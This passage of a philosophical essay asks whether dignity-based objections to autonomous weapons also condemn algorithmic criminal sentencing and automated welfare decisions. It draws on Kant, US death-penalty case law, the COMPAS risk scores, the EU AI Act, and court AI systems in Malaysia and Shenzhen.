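Nobody disputes that killing differs from sentencing, refusing and rejecting. Death is irreversible. It destroys the person whose ends others ought to respect, and it leaves nobody to appeal or receive compensation. Most people also rank the right to life above other rights. But anyone who objects to autonomous weapons but not to sentencing systems must show that one of these features explains why a machine's decision to kill is wrong even when a soldier could permissibly make the same decision. A feature that only makes mistakes worse is not enough, because the perfect weapon makes none. The feature must also be missing from the gravest decisions that stop short of killing, such as imprisoning someone for life, refusing him life-saving treatment, or crippling him.

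### Irreversibility

Nobody can revive a man whom a weapon has killed by mistake, which is a strong reason to require accurate weapons and to have someone check the target before the weapon fires. But if the man was a lawful target whom a conscientious soldier would also have shot, there was no mistake to reverse.

A defender of the objection might reply that everyone has a claim to have a human being consider their case before they suffer something grave, and that killing is special because it makes the denial of that claim permanent. When a computer sends the burglar to prison, a judge can still read her file next month and give her, late, the consideration the court owed her. Nobody can do this for the dead soldier. But the court wrongs the burglar even if a judge later reads her file, because she has the same claim to prior consideration as the soldier. Death is also not the only irreversible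 harm, since a blinded soldier does not recover his sight and a prisoner does not get back the two years he has served.

Irreversibility matters more for mercy. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) reviews the dignity-based arguments against autonomous weapons and finds only one that is both valid and distinct from other worries, which is that human soldiers sometimes spare enemies they may lawfully kill and machines are unlikely to do so. A prisoner can receive mercy years after her trial, but a soldier must receive it before the shot is fired. This point concerns correct decisions, since the spared enemy was a lawful target.

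Zając thinks other considerations easily outweigh the absence of mercy, because somebody else usually suffers the consequences when a soldier is merciful. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in the American Civil War, General Ulysses Grant saw enemy soldiers fleeing across a bridge and held back his artillery, partly because he hoped to capture them soon. Over the following week those men fought his troops desperately, and he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. An ordinary soldier knows much less than Grant did about what harm his mercy will do, and he has no authority to impose the risk on his comrades. A judge has the authority to be lenient, and leniency towards a burglar seldom puts anyone's life at risk. If the absence of mercy counts against machines, it may count more heavily in court than on the battlefield.

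### Destroying the person

In Kant's terms, killing destroys a rational agent with ends of his own, which is what has dignity. That explains why killing needs an exceptionally good justification, whether a person or a machine does it. To explain what is wrong with a machine doing it, anyone who thinks killing is a special case must connect destroying a person with what machines lack.

Bonnie Docherty, who wrote an early report on autonomous weapons for Human Rights Watch, says in a passage Zając quotes that before taking a life, one must "truly understand the value of a human life". A machine could not do so if Skerker and colleagues are right that this understanding requires a sense of one's own mortality. They mean the feeling, which people develop as they grow up, that they will die just as their grandparents did. Even children know that people die, but that knowledge is not enough. On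 this view, machines lack something that bears on killing in particular.

It also bears on other decisions, though. An insurance official who refuses to pay for a life-saving drug ought to understand death as well as a soldier does. If only someone who could suffer a loss can understand it, then a machine, which has no youth to lose, cannot understand what a woman of twenty loses by spending ten years in prison.

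Zając objects to the requirement itself, because very few soldiers who fought well in just wars can have had such thoughts as they fired, and nobody could check whether they had. He concludes that an enemy has a right to be treated in certain ways, but no right to have the soldier think certain thoughts. This is a fair reply to Docherty, but it does not refute Skerker and colleagues, who require only the capacity for such thoughts.

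A defender could appeal instead to what happens afterwards. After the state sentences a prisoner, guards, teachers and parole boards have years in which to treat her as a person, so an automated sentence is one episode in a long relationship. A killing is the last thing anyone does to the person killed, so if nobody treats him as a person then, nobody can do so later. This is probably the best reason to think that killing is special. But it shows that the failure is graver when someone dies, not that it occurs only then. And because "humanity" in Kant's sense is rational agency, a weapon that left a man permanently unconscious would end the relationship just as completely without killing him.

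### Nobody left to appeal

The housing claimant can ask for a review and, if he wins, collect what the office owes him, while the dead soldier can do neither. This difference, too, matters mostly when the decision was wrong. If the refusal was correct, the review will uphold it and the office owes the claimant nothing. Similarly, a soldier crippled in a lawful attack is alive to demand compensation but has no claim to any.

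However, an appeal is also meant to let a person put his case to someone. A claimant may find a correct refusal easier to accept from an official who has listened to him, and on the discretion version of the objection he has a right to that hearing. So the objection to an automated decision is weaker if a human will hear the appeal.

The lack of an appeal still doesn't separate killing from other decisions. A benefits office could abolish its appeals. A patient who needs an urgent operation may die before anyone hears his appeal against his insurer's refusal. A human sniper doesn't give his target a hearing either, so the lack of an appeal cannot be what makes the robot worse.

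### The rank of the right to life

Ranking rights by importance can show how much an infringement matters, but not why it would be worse if a machine had decided on it. If automated decisions are more objectionable when the right at stake is more important, killing may be the most objectionable case and life imprisonment a close second, but they would differ only in degree.

The right to life also does not clearly rank above every other right. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers on sight, but they may never torture them, so in one respect the right not to suffer torture ranks above the right to life. Kahn also counts torture and enslavement among the gravest offences against dignity.

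A human enemy may permissibly shoot the soldier, so the right to life no longer protects him from attack. His complaint about the machine must therefore rest on something else. Skerker and colleagues think it rests on how he lost that protection and to whom he lost it.

### What soldiers agree to

Skerker and colleagues use an unspoken contract to distinguish robots from missiles, and their appeal to it is also the most serious attempt to explain why soldiers in particular might have this complaint. They argue that a soldier who enlists permits attack only by enemies who can bear duties, and that an officer cannot transfer this permission to a machine. They say a machine cannot bear duties because it can obey moral rules but cannot understand them as moral.

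Skerker and colleagues hold that only a being with duties can receive a permission, even though having a permission sounds easier than having a duty. They argue that we trust people with permissions because they can judge when not to use them. A landlord, for example, has a right to evict a tenant for not paying the rent, but she may decide to wait if he fell behind because he became seriously ill. An army of trained dogs, small children or sadistic killers would lack that judgement or the concern behind it, and sending one would also break the contract. A volunteer wounded by a robot has reason to resent the officer who sent it, though he would have no reason to resent an enemy soldier who shot him.

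The argument does not depend on the soldier's death. He gives up his claim against attack, so a robot that only broke his legs would also breach the contract. At most, the argument limits the complaint to soldiers.

Conscripts make even that doubtful. Skerker and colleagues set them aside, saying that it would take a more complex argument to show why conscripts must accept the same terms. If a conscript kept his claim not to be killed, because he never chose to fight, then a human enemy who shoots him also wrongs him, and the contract cannot explain why being killed by a robot is a further wrong. If he gave up the claim because everyone has a duty to support just institutions, which is how Skerker and colleagues ground the contract, then enlisting does not explain why he lost it, and the same duty applies to people who have never served in an army.

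Skerker and colleagues accept that killing makes the case special. On their account, civilians whose own army is fighting for them have accepted some risk of dying as a side effect of lawful enemy attacks, because they expect their army to impose the same risk on foreigners. But they have accepted it only from people who will weigh those deaths against the military gain with proper reluctance. So if a robot causes exactly as many civilian deaths as a careful officer would have, its user still wrongs the dead. A civilian whom the enemy kills deliberately, however, never gave anyone permission to attack him, and he has the same complaint whether his killer is a soldier or a machine.

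The same theory covers the police, so the burglar could also complain that she never authorised a computer to detain her. The contract therefore explains a complaint about unauthorised power, which applies to many uses of force besides killing.

It may not explain people's horror at the weapons either, as Skerker and colleagues recognise. A terrorist disguised as a civilian also has no permission to attack a soldier, yet they think people feel very differently about being killed by such a terrorist than about being hunted by a robot. One of the three admits to not sharing the special aversion to robots.

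### "Death is different" in American law

American judges have argued for half a century about whether death differs from other punishments. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment, and in three leading cases judges considered whether a legislature may make a severe sentence mandatory, so that no one considers the individual offender. Although these cases don't involve computers, a mandatory sentence resembles a crude automated decision, because the result follows once the offender falls into a category.

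In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court objected to laws that let juries choose who should die without any standards to guide them. North Carolina responded by making death automatic for first-degree murder. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), a majority of the Court struck that law down. The three justices who wrote the leading opinion complained that the law treated offenders as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". They considered attention to the individual merely good policy for most sentences but a constitutional requirement for a death sentence, because death differs in kind from imprisonment of any length.

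They gave two reasons for this. Because death is final, a court needs to be surer that it is the right punishment, which is a point about error. But they also appealed to a "fundamental respect for humanity", and that reason would apply even if every sentence were correct. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, pointed out that a man sentenced to death in North Carolina would escape the penalty, while an identical man convicted on identical evidence in Florida, Georgia or Texas would not. He thought this result freakish. Anyone who accepts the Kantian objection has to accept such results, because it implies that two identical outcomes can differ in how well they respect a person, depending on how people reached them.

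The U.S. Supreme Court's *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) concerned a man with no earlier felony convictions who had received an automatic sentence of life without parole for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine. The majority refused to extend the requirement of individual consideration to him. They pointed out that life without parole leaves some hope, since the executive can grant clemency and the legislature can shorten sentences. They also doubted that the requirement, once extended beyond death sentences, could stop at life without parole, which for a man of sixty-five hardly differs from a long fixed term. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that the line between death and prison is objective, whereas judges have no clear standard for telling one prison term from another.

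These are good reasons for a court to treat death as a special case, but they are mainly about what courts can administer. The possibility of clemency does concern the prisoner, but it offers only a chance that somebody will consider him later, and somebody may still have owed him consideration at the start.

In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the requirement of individual consideration from death sentences to life without parole for juveniles. The case concerned two boys who were fourteen at the time of their crimes. Both had automatically received life without parole, although one of them, Kuntrell Jackson, had not fired the shot that killed a shop worker during a robbery. The majority likened the sentence to death because it takes away the rest of a young person's life "by a forfeiture that is irrevocable" and abandons any hope of reforming him. It left *Harmelin*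 in place for adults, remarking that if death is different, "children are different too". Courts may still impose the sentence on a juvenile, but someone must first consider his age, his home and his part in the crime.

*The Youth Discount*, a law review article, describes the Court as having repudiated its "death is different" doctrine in the juvenile cases. That overstates the change for adults, to whom *Harmelin* still applies under the federal Constitution. But the distinction between death and other sentences has weakened for some adults too. Ohl (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down mandatory life sentences for 2nd-degree convictions*, reports that Pennsylvania's highest court has ended automatic life without parole for felony murder, a crime that can cover the getaway driver in a robbery where someone is killed. According to the summary in the Gault Center's *Commonwealth v. Lee*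 (2026), the judges relied on Pennsylvania's constitution, which they read as more protective than the Eighth Amendment.

The American cases support the Kantian objection in one respect, because they show that serious people can think a person has a right to a certain kind of process even when it would not change the outcome. But the justices demanded attention to the individual, which human judges applying a mandatory sentence had failed to give. A machine that read and weighed the evidence about a defendant's childhood might do better than those judges did. Only the recognition or the reasons version of the objection could exclude that machine, and the justices had no occasion to consider either.

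Even human soldiers do not give their enemies this attention. Zając argues that soldiers attack one another as threats, and that a threat may call for deadly force whatever else is true of the person who poses it. A sniper does not consider an infantryman's childhood before shooting. If death by itself entitled a person to the individual consideration that *Woodson* requires, almost all killing in war would be wrong, whether humans or robots did it.

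### High stakes and duties of care

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) draws the line elsewhere, around decisions in which the stakes are high and the decision-maker already has duties towards the person affected. Her examples include a defendant facing life in prison and a patient refused cover for a life-saving treatment. She holds that each deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will do to that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who simply reads out a computer's sentence does not bear it, so the defendant is denied recognition respect, even if every expert agrees the sentence is right.

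The existing duties let Susienka say who should have made the decision, a question that is awkward for other versions of the objection. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her court, and a doctor owes care to his patients. If either hands the decision to a machine, we know who has failed in their duty. These duties also give her a reply to anyone who expects machines to become moral agents. Even if they did, she asks, why should people hand their responsibilities to something that does not stand in the same relationships?

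Susienka thinks that the decision-makers lose something too. A judge who applies a harsh law to one person after another has to keep asking whether the law is a good one. If computers applied the laws instead, judges and citizens might stop asking, and might stop feeling responsible for the laws.

If high stakes were enough for the objection to apply, it would cover judges and doctors who rely on algorithms as well as users of autonomous weapons. Susienka, however, treats weapons as "importantly distinct", because battlefield decisions are often hurried and because her own cases involve duties of care. An infantryman has no such duty to the man he is aiming at, although he must accept his surrender. If the objection required a duty of care, a burglar in court would have a better complaint than a soldier under fire, which is the opposite of what campaigners against autonomous weapons suppose.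 But Susienka seems to think the duty only strengthens the objection, since she argues that respect requires a moral agent to make high-stakes decisions and that this is "even more true" where a special relationship exists. On that reading, the objection applies to weapons, courts and hospitals, and the last two have an extra reason to leave the decision to humans.

Her account has some gaps. The official who refuses to pay for a treatment is usually not the patient's doctor and may never have met him, so the required relationship may not exist in one of her main examples. She also complains that machines judge people by statistics about others, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That can't be right, because doctors use statistics about other patients whenever they choose a treatment, and their patients benefit. Her complaint is more convincing about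 what a person deserves than about what will happen to him. For example, a defendant can fairly object to a longer sentence based on what his neighbours have done.

Susienka expects the protected decisions to be those about our liberty, health and relationships, but she doesn't say exactly where high stakes begin and would leave the details to public deliberation. She also allows that a society might knowingly accept the loss for the sake of other benefits, and that someone whose group has suffered biased treatment in the courts might prefer an AI judge.

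### Kind, threshold or degree

There are three ways to fit killing into a general account of automated decisions. One is to say that killing differs in kind, so the objection applies only to killing. *Harmelin* takes this approach, which is attractive because people can usually tell whether a decision kills someone. But justifying it morally would require a feature that only killing has and that explains what is wrong with the machine's part. The permanence of death, the lost chance of mercy and the end of the relationship all make a disrespectful decision worse, but none of them explains why a decision should be disrespectful only when somebody dies.

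Another possibility is a threshold, with the objection applying in full above a certain level of stakes and not at all below it. This is the natural way to read Susienka's proposal. The objection would then cover life imprisonment and the refusal of life-saving treatment as well as killing, but not parking permits. The weakness is that, somewhere in the range of prison sentences, a single month would have to make the difference between a serious wrong and no wrong. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument in *Miller*, Justice Antonin Scalia asked the boys' lawyer, "What about 50 years?" If fifty years is above the threshold, one can ask about forty, and so on down to the burglar's two.

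The remaining possibility is the sliding scale, which suits the pro tanto view of Purves and colleagues. Killing and permanent loss of consciousness would be at the top, with life imprisonment not far below. A two-year sentence would count for less, but still a good deal, and the weight of refusing a claimant housing benefit would depend on whether they had anywhere else to live. The scale fits the features of killing better than the alternatives do, because those features affect how grave the wrong is.

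Legislators could still draw a line on a moral scale, much as they set a speed limit without thinking that driving becomes dangerous at one mile an hour above it. They might reasonably draw it at killing, or at any loss of liberty. That would be a decision about which rule works best, and people subject to decisions just below the line would still have a complaint.

It is less clear what the scale should measure. If it measures only what a person loses, the soldier, who loses his life, ranks far above the burglar, who loses two years to prison. But a criminal sentence also expresses blame, and a lawful attack in war need not. If the objection is about how others regard a person when they decide what to do to him, blame should count as well as loss, and the two cases are closer than the difference in loss suggests.

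## Does the objection condemn algorithmic sentencing?

A soldier can be a lawful target without having done anything wrong. The enemy may shoot even a conscript who despises his own government, because he belongs to the force that threatens them. But when a court sends the burglar to prison for two years, it also tells her publicly how badly she behaved. That blame may make the Kantian objection stronger in court than in war, although she loses far less than a soldier who is killed.

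The tasks also differ. A man's uniform, weapon and position are mostly what make him a threat, and one can imagine a machine detecting these as well as a person could. But what the burglar deserves isn't something anyone detects in that way.

### Kant on punishment

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant writes that punishment by a court "can never be inflicted merely as a means to promote some other good", either for the criminal or for society (6:331). The court must find that the offender deserves punishment before anyone may consider how punishing him might be useful. Kant imagines doctors proposing to spare a condemned man's life if he agrees to dangerous experiments. He thinks a court would reject the proposal with contempt, because justice that someone can buy is no longer justice. Duindam, in *How can punishment be justified?*, takes Kant to mean that a court may not make a sentence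 harsher or lighter because doing so would be useful.

Kant also limits how the state may punish. He thinks that murderers must die, but that their executioners must not mistreat them. At 6:463 he says that we owe even a vicious man some respect as a human being, and that some punishments dishonour humanity itself, such as quartering a man, having dogs tear him apart, or cutting off his nose and ears. He adds that such punishments make onlookers ashamed to belong to a species that can be treated this way.

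So for Kant a punishment can be fully deserved and still disrespectful, and an objection to a correct automated sentence depends on this. But his examples are punishments that degrade the body in front of a crowd. Two years in prison are the same two years whether a judge or an algorithm chose the term, so an automated sentence could degrade the burglar only because an algorithm chose it, and Kant doesn't discuss whether the source of a sentence can make it degrading.

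Other parts of Kant's theory seem to support algorithmic sentencing. He wants courts to match punishment to crime by a strict principle of equality, and he distrusts every other measure as "fluctuating". In a passage that Duindam quotes, he forbids punishing anyone out of hatred, which a computer does not feel. At 6:313 he compares the powers of the state to the steps of a syllogism, with the law as the first premise and the judge's verdict as the conclusion. However, he had argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that rules cannot supply the judgement needed to apply them, because any rule for applying rules would itself take judgement to apply. A Kantian can therefore hold that a sentence should follow from the law without believing that it follows mechanically. Duindam also points out that Kant wants the punishment to fit the offender's "inner wickedness", which neither judges nor machines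 can reliably measure.

### Can a machine blame?

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, because it expresses condemnation. Andreas von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth built a theory of sentencing on a similar idea. According to *Recognising State Blame in Sentencing*, they hold that a proportionate sentence conveys censure to the offender, the victim and society, and treats the offender as an agent capable of moral deliberation and response. Antony Duff, who also defends this approach, hopes that the offender will come to understand what she did and repent. Censure distinguishes a prison sentence from quarantine, which may confine a person for just as long without suggesting that she did wrong.

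If punishment addresses the offender, Darwall's later work gives a reason to think that a machine cannot do the addressing. According to the summary in *A.I. and the Second-Person Standpoint*, moral obligations are demands that people make of one another, and these demands get their authority from the standing that each recognises in the other. A judge who blames a burglar is bound by the same rule against breaking into houses, and the burglar could blame the judge for breaking it. A computer is not open to blame in return. It could explain very well why burglary wrongs the people who live in the house, but it would have no standing to demand that the burglar respect the rule.

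One reply is that the state does the blaming, through many people. Legislators made burglary a crime, and the jury's conviction already condemns her. The computer only sets the length of her sentence, but the length is also part of the message, because five years express much stronger condemnation than one. The philosopher Isaac Taylor argues that a judge who always adopts an algorithm's figure does not express the opinion that one crime was worse than another, since he has formed no such opinion.

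That can't be quite right, because an offender is still condemned when a judge imposes a mandatory sentence she privately thinks excessive. The sentence expresses the legislators' opinion of what the crime deserves, and it would still do so if a computer applied a scale they wrote. But a model trained on thousands of old cases may give the burglar 24 months rather than 20 although no legislator, official or judge ever considered which of the two her crime deserved. The objection is most convincing there, because the sentence is presented as the community's view of her conduct and nobody in the community has formed one.

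All of this assumes punishment is meant to censure, which not everybody accepts. In *A Critique of Von Hirsch's Censure Theory*, Brooks (2025) identifies three problems in how that theory justifies and distributes punishment, and argues that not all of them can be solved. Somebody who thinks prisons exist only to prevent crime has no reason to care whether a machine can blame an offender. But they would have to accept that the state may use offenders for the benefit of others, which Kant denied.

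### Scores that predict crime

Courts can use a computer to estimate the risk that an offender will commit more crimes, to recommend a sentence, or to fix one. In the leading case on risk scores, now ten years old, a Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's results from a program called COMPAS before sentencing him to six years for attempting to flee the police. COMPAS estimates the risk of reoffending from an offender's record and a long questionnaire. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports Loomis's complaint that he could not challenge the program's accuracy because the company behind it would not reveal how it worked. He also objected that the program took account of his sex.

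In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal. The company's own account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stresses that the trial judge had independent grounds for the sentence, so the score did not determine it. But the justices barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required whoever presents it to include written warnings. According to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the justices were concerned about how the program's risk factors correlate with race, and noted that Wisconsin had not tested the program on the state's population.

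These conditions come close to Kant's order of reasoning. The court first decides whether to imprison the offender, and for how long, based on what he did. It considers the prediction only afterwards, for instance when deciding how closely to supervise him. A court that lengthened his sentence because of a high score would be using him to protect other people.

But a judge who added a year because the defendant seemed dangerous would do the same thing without a computer. Kant objects to punishing people for predicted crimes, and judges have long predicted crimes. The machine perhaps makes the wrong more obvious. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, lists financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of friends or relatives among the things that can raise a person's score. She warns that algorithms may treat people as predestined to offend. An offender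 can answer an accusation about what she did, but her parents' neglect gives her nothing to answer. The reduction version of the objection applies well here, since the program treats her as something to forecast rather than as someone who will decide what to do.

The European Union has written part of this complaint into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on assessing their personality or on profiling them, which means evaluating them automatically from personal data. In the preamble, the legislators appeal to the presumption of innocence and say that people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

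The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The authorities may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's part in a crime if verifiable facts already connect him with it. The Act also permits tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, provided that they do not rely on profiling alone, but it classes them as "high-risk" and attaches special duties to their use. A score for the burglar that drew on the proven facts of her offence would probably count as high-risk rather than forbidden. Tools that help judges interpret and apply the law are also high-risk, and the legislators add that such tools may support judges but must not replace them.

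Dancy writes that risk scores inform sentencing, security classification and parole across the world. In *Report on Artificial Intelligence and the Administration of Justice*, Tiarks writes that the main reasons for using them in England and Wales are cost and efficiency, though supporters also hope for less arbitrary decisions. If a score only helps a probation service decide which offenders get scarce places on a treatment programme, it is not a judgement on anyone, and the Kantian has little to object to.

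### Recommended sentences

Malaysia has gone further. A magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu first used a program to recommend sentences in February 2020, in drug cases, and the judiciary announced in 2021 that it would introduce a similar system on the Malay peninsula in stages. AI Atlas' *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a judge using that system enters the quantity of drugs and such facts as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record. The program then recommends a range based on past sentences in comparable cases, which does not bind the judge. As of July 2026 Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, so the main restraint was judges' general duty to exercise independent judgement.

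In the pilot, at least, judges used their freedom to depart from the recommendation. SoyaCincau's *AI is already being tested in Malaysian courts* (2022) reports an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, which found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases. In the rest, some gave lighter sentences, and others gave heavier ones because they thought the recommended sentence too weak a deterrent. Ismail, a defence lawyer quoted in the article, objected that judges consider mitigating factors and use discretion, whereas "AI cannot use discretion". This is true of the Malaysian program, which cannot take account of facts that its form has no field for. But a judge who is free to depart from the recommendation can still consider those facts, so the objection has force only against judges who let the program decide for them.

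The program can affect the offender's case in a less obvious way. AI Atlas mentions a defendant whose first judge exceeded the program's recommendation, after which an appeal court reduced the sentence without explaining why. If a sentence is a message about what someone did, this defendant received three different figures and no reason for the last one. The program did not cause this, since people wrote both judgments. The case also shows that human courts do not always address offenders as the censure theory assumes.

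Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, have used a large language model since June 2024, at first in civil and commercial cases and now in criminal and administrative ones too. *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Liu Zhuang by the business news outlet 第一财经, puts the number of cases at over 600,000. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying out the system. Liu says the judge first reaches a provisional decision, the model drafts reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the draft. China's Supreme People's Court has ruled that AI may not replace judges however far the technology develops, a position close to Asaro's. The rule also has a practical basis, because judges in China are accountable for life for the quality of their cases.

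A defender of the objection should be only partly reassured. A human being decides, but if the sentence is supposed to explain to the offender what they did wrong, the reasons are a large part of it. A judge can make a draft her own, much as a minister can mean every word of a speech that somebody else wrote. She can also sign a persuasive argument that had nothing to do with her decision, and an offender who tries to answer it is then answering reasons that nobody acted on. Liu has a related worry, which he calls an echo of bias. A judge who has to write out her own reasons sometimes discovers that they do not hold up, and she may lose that chance if a machine supplies a well-organised defence of whatever she thought first. He told 第一财经 that there is not yet enough evidence that this happens.

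### The case for letting the machine decide

None of these systems sets a prison sentence on its own. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that in principle a program should. He reasons that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than judges do, and that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. On his view, we therefore ought to use the program unless there are stronger reasons against it.

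Thomsen supports the first claim by arguing that people are bad at weighing many factors at once. They take mental shortcuts and find reasons afterwards, whereas a program gives each factor the same weight every time. He anticipates the objection that every case is unique. He agrees, but replies that most of what makes a case unique is irrelevant, like the victim's favourite breakfast cereal, and that we can use a theory of just sentencing to identify the facts that matter. People would still have to decide what to charge the offender with and whether there were mitigating circumstances, and the program would determine only how much those circumstances counted.

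This would meet part of the discretion version of the objection, since a human being could record that the burglar's case was unusual. But she could not decide that it was unusual enough to make the whole scale inappropriate.

Thomsen wants people to code a theory of just sentencing by hand, rather than have the program learn from past sentences. He thinks that courts have punished too harshly for decades and that a program trained on their sentences would reproduce their mistakes. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* raises the same problem for anyone who values such systems for their consistency. If judges have been giving burglars twice the sentence they deserve, a model trained on their decisions will consistently do the same.

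Since philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, he suggests combining several, each weighted by how likely we think it is to be true. Suppose that three theories have probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, and recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The combined sentence is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days.

Thomsen notes that a proper version would be more complicated, because many theories count too much punishment as worse than too little. The method is a sensible way to hedge against moral error. But the resulting sentence is a very strange message to send the offender, because none of the three theories implies that she deserves 101 days, and perhaps no person thinks so either. Legislators also compromise over the length of sentences, but each of them can at least tell her why he accepted the result.

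The evidence against human judges is nonetheless serious. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 and found that it predicted crime more accurately than the judges had. They also found that the city could have used it to reduce both crime and the proportion of prisoners who belonged to minorities. This shows that experienced judges can be worse than they think at a task they perform every day, but it does not show that an algorithm would be better at deciding what people deserve, because bail depends on prediction.

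A Kantian should also value consistency for its own sake. If two women commit the same burglary and one gets three years because she drew the stricter judge, her extra time in prison has nothing to do with what she did. Duindam reads Kant as requiring identical punishments for equally wrong acts. Pfaff's argument that using accurate weapons can show respect works better when applied to courts, because the people being sentenced are among those who gain from consistent sentencing. Some offenders would lose the benefit of a lenient judge, but they had no claim to that luck.

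Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* describes sentencing as an individualised assessment of the offender, the offence and the public interest, but notes that detailed federal guidelines in the United States have already narrowed the judge's discretion. The guidelines are essentially a table. The judge finds the row for the seriousness of the offence and the column for the offender's record, and reads off a range of months. If that is acceptable, it seems arbitrary to object when a computer reads the same table.

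The federal guidelines have been advisory since 2005, however, so a judge can depart from a range she finds unjust. Many judges disliked the guidelines when they were binding, and a defender of the Kantian objection can say that binding tables were wrong too. But that complaint, like Heyns's about mandatory sentences, is about rigid rules rather than machines.

Thomsen himself doubts that anyone should build the program. He argues that politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment, and that in some countries judges use their discretion to soften the effect. A program written under the same political pressure would apply the harsh scale to everyone. His worry is about bad outcomes rather than dignity, but it gives the objector some support, since it suggests that punishment stays tolerable partly because the people who impose it can balk. Susienka made a similar point about judges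 who have to keep asking whether a law is a good one. The point also matters for comparing judges with algorithms. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* argues that we cannot call an algorithm an improvement without some ideal to measure it against, and it proposes asking whether the judge or the algorithm makes the more legitimate decision.

### Mercy and a hearing

Critics of automated sentencing often say that a machine cannot show mercy. Part of what people call mercy is accuracy. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to a thief who stole to feed her children is recognising that she deserves less, and a good enough program could do that. Mercy in the strict sense means giving someone less than she deserves. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy doubted whether judges should do this at all, because their job is to uphold the law and they have no right to give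 such leniency. Kant was stricter, calling the right to grant clemency the most slippery of the sovereign's rights and refusing to let the sovereign use it for crimes that subjects commit against one another.

A programmer could instruct the machine to shorten one sentence in twenty, but that would be a lottery. If she instead listed the circumstances that call for leniency, offenders who met the conditions would be entitled to it. Mercy in the strict sense is neither random nor owed, so a machine probably cannot show it. This is a loss only if courts should sometimes be merciful, and anyone who thinks they should must accept that similar offenders will then receive different sentences.

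The argument about being heard is better. Before passing sentence, an American federal judge must personally ask the defendant whether she wants to speak, even if her lawyer has already said everything useful. What she says sometimes changes the sentence. Speaking can matter even when the sentence stays the same, because if punishing her is a way of addressing her as a moral agent, she ought to be able to answer. A machine could take account of her words and might judge the sincerity of her remorse better than a tired judge would. But an apology needs somebody who can accept or reject it. A probation officer could hear her while the computer sets the sentence, but a listener with no influence over the decision can offer little more than sympathy.

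A recent Arizona case shows that it can matter a great deal to a court who is speaking. Brown's (2026) *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* describes a sentencing at which the dead man's family played a video that recreated his face and voice. In it he appeared to forgive the man who had shot him, in words his sister had imagined for him. The judge praised the video as genuine and imposed a sentence of ten and a half years. In *State v. Horcasitas* (2026), the appeal court upheld the conviction but set aside the sentence because the video, though everyone knew it was artificial, presented the sister's words as the victim's own.

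The appeal court was concerned with reliability, so its ruling does not establish a right to a human judge. But just as the video attributed to the victim forgiveness he never expressed, a sentence from a trained model would attribute to the community a condemnation that none of its members had reached. The resemblance is closest for grave crimes, where condemnation matters most. It hardly applies to a fixed speeding fine, which is closer to what Feinberg calls a mere penalty, and which a computer can issue without insulting anyone.

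### Choosing a machine

Some people already agree to let a machine judge their disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft before issuing the award. If a builder and a supplier who disagreed about an invoice agreed to use it without the human reviewer, the loser would seem to have no complaint about dignity.

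Their consent may explain this, but so may the fact that nobody is blaming them. Suppose instead that a court forced the same two companies to use the AI arbitrator. The losing company could reasonably complain that the state had denied it access to a judge. It could not very convincingly complain of being treated with contempt, since the only question was who owed what. The absence of blame therefore seems to explain much of why the arbitration does not seem contemptuous.

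Suppose the burglar may choose between a judge and a machine. She belongs to a group that local judges have treated badly, so she picks the machine, as Susienka allowed such a person might. If her complaint against automated sentencing rests on a right to be heard, she can presumably give up that right, just as defendants give up their right to a jury. But Kant did not think consent was enough. The condemned man in his example agrees to the experiments, and the court must still refuse, because the state owes the public justice and may not bargain with it. Similarly, if a sentence is supposed to express the community's judgement, the burglar cannot release the community from its duty to judge.

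Her consent might do little to justify using the machine anyway. An arbitrator has authority only because both parties agreed to it, and either could have gone to court instead. A defendant never agreed to the criminal court's authority and cannot refuse it. If she is in jail awaiting sentence, and the judge has no free date for eight months while the machine could sentence her tomorrow, she may choose the machine simply because she wants to know when she can go home.

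## Does the objection condemn automated denial of welfare?

A court that sends the burglar to prison blames her, but a benefits office can refuse the housing claimant without blaming him. It refuses him because his income is above the limit, and it would refuse anyone else with that income, regardless of their character. If he has a complaint about a computer making the decision, it probably comes from the discretion version of the objection, under which he is entitled to have somebody consider whether the rule ought to apply to him.

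Asaro took that idea from due process, which suits administrative decisions better than combat. But welfare is also a hard test for it, because in many decisions about benefits an official has nothing to consider.

### When a clerk adds no judgement

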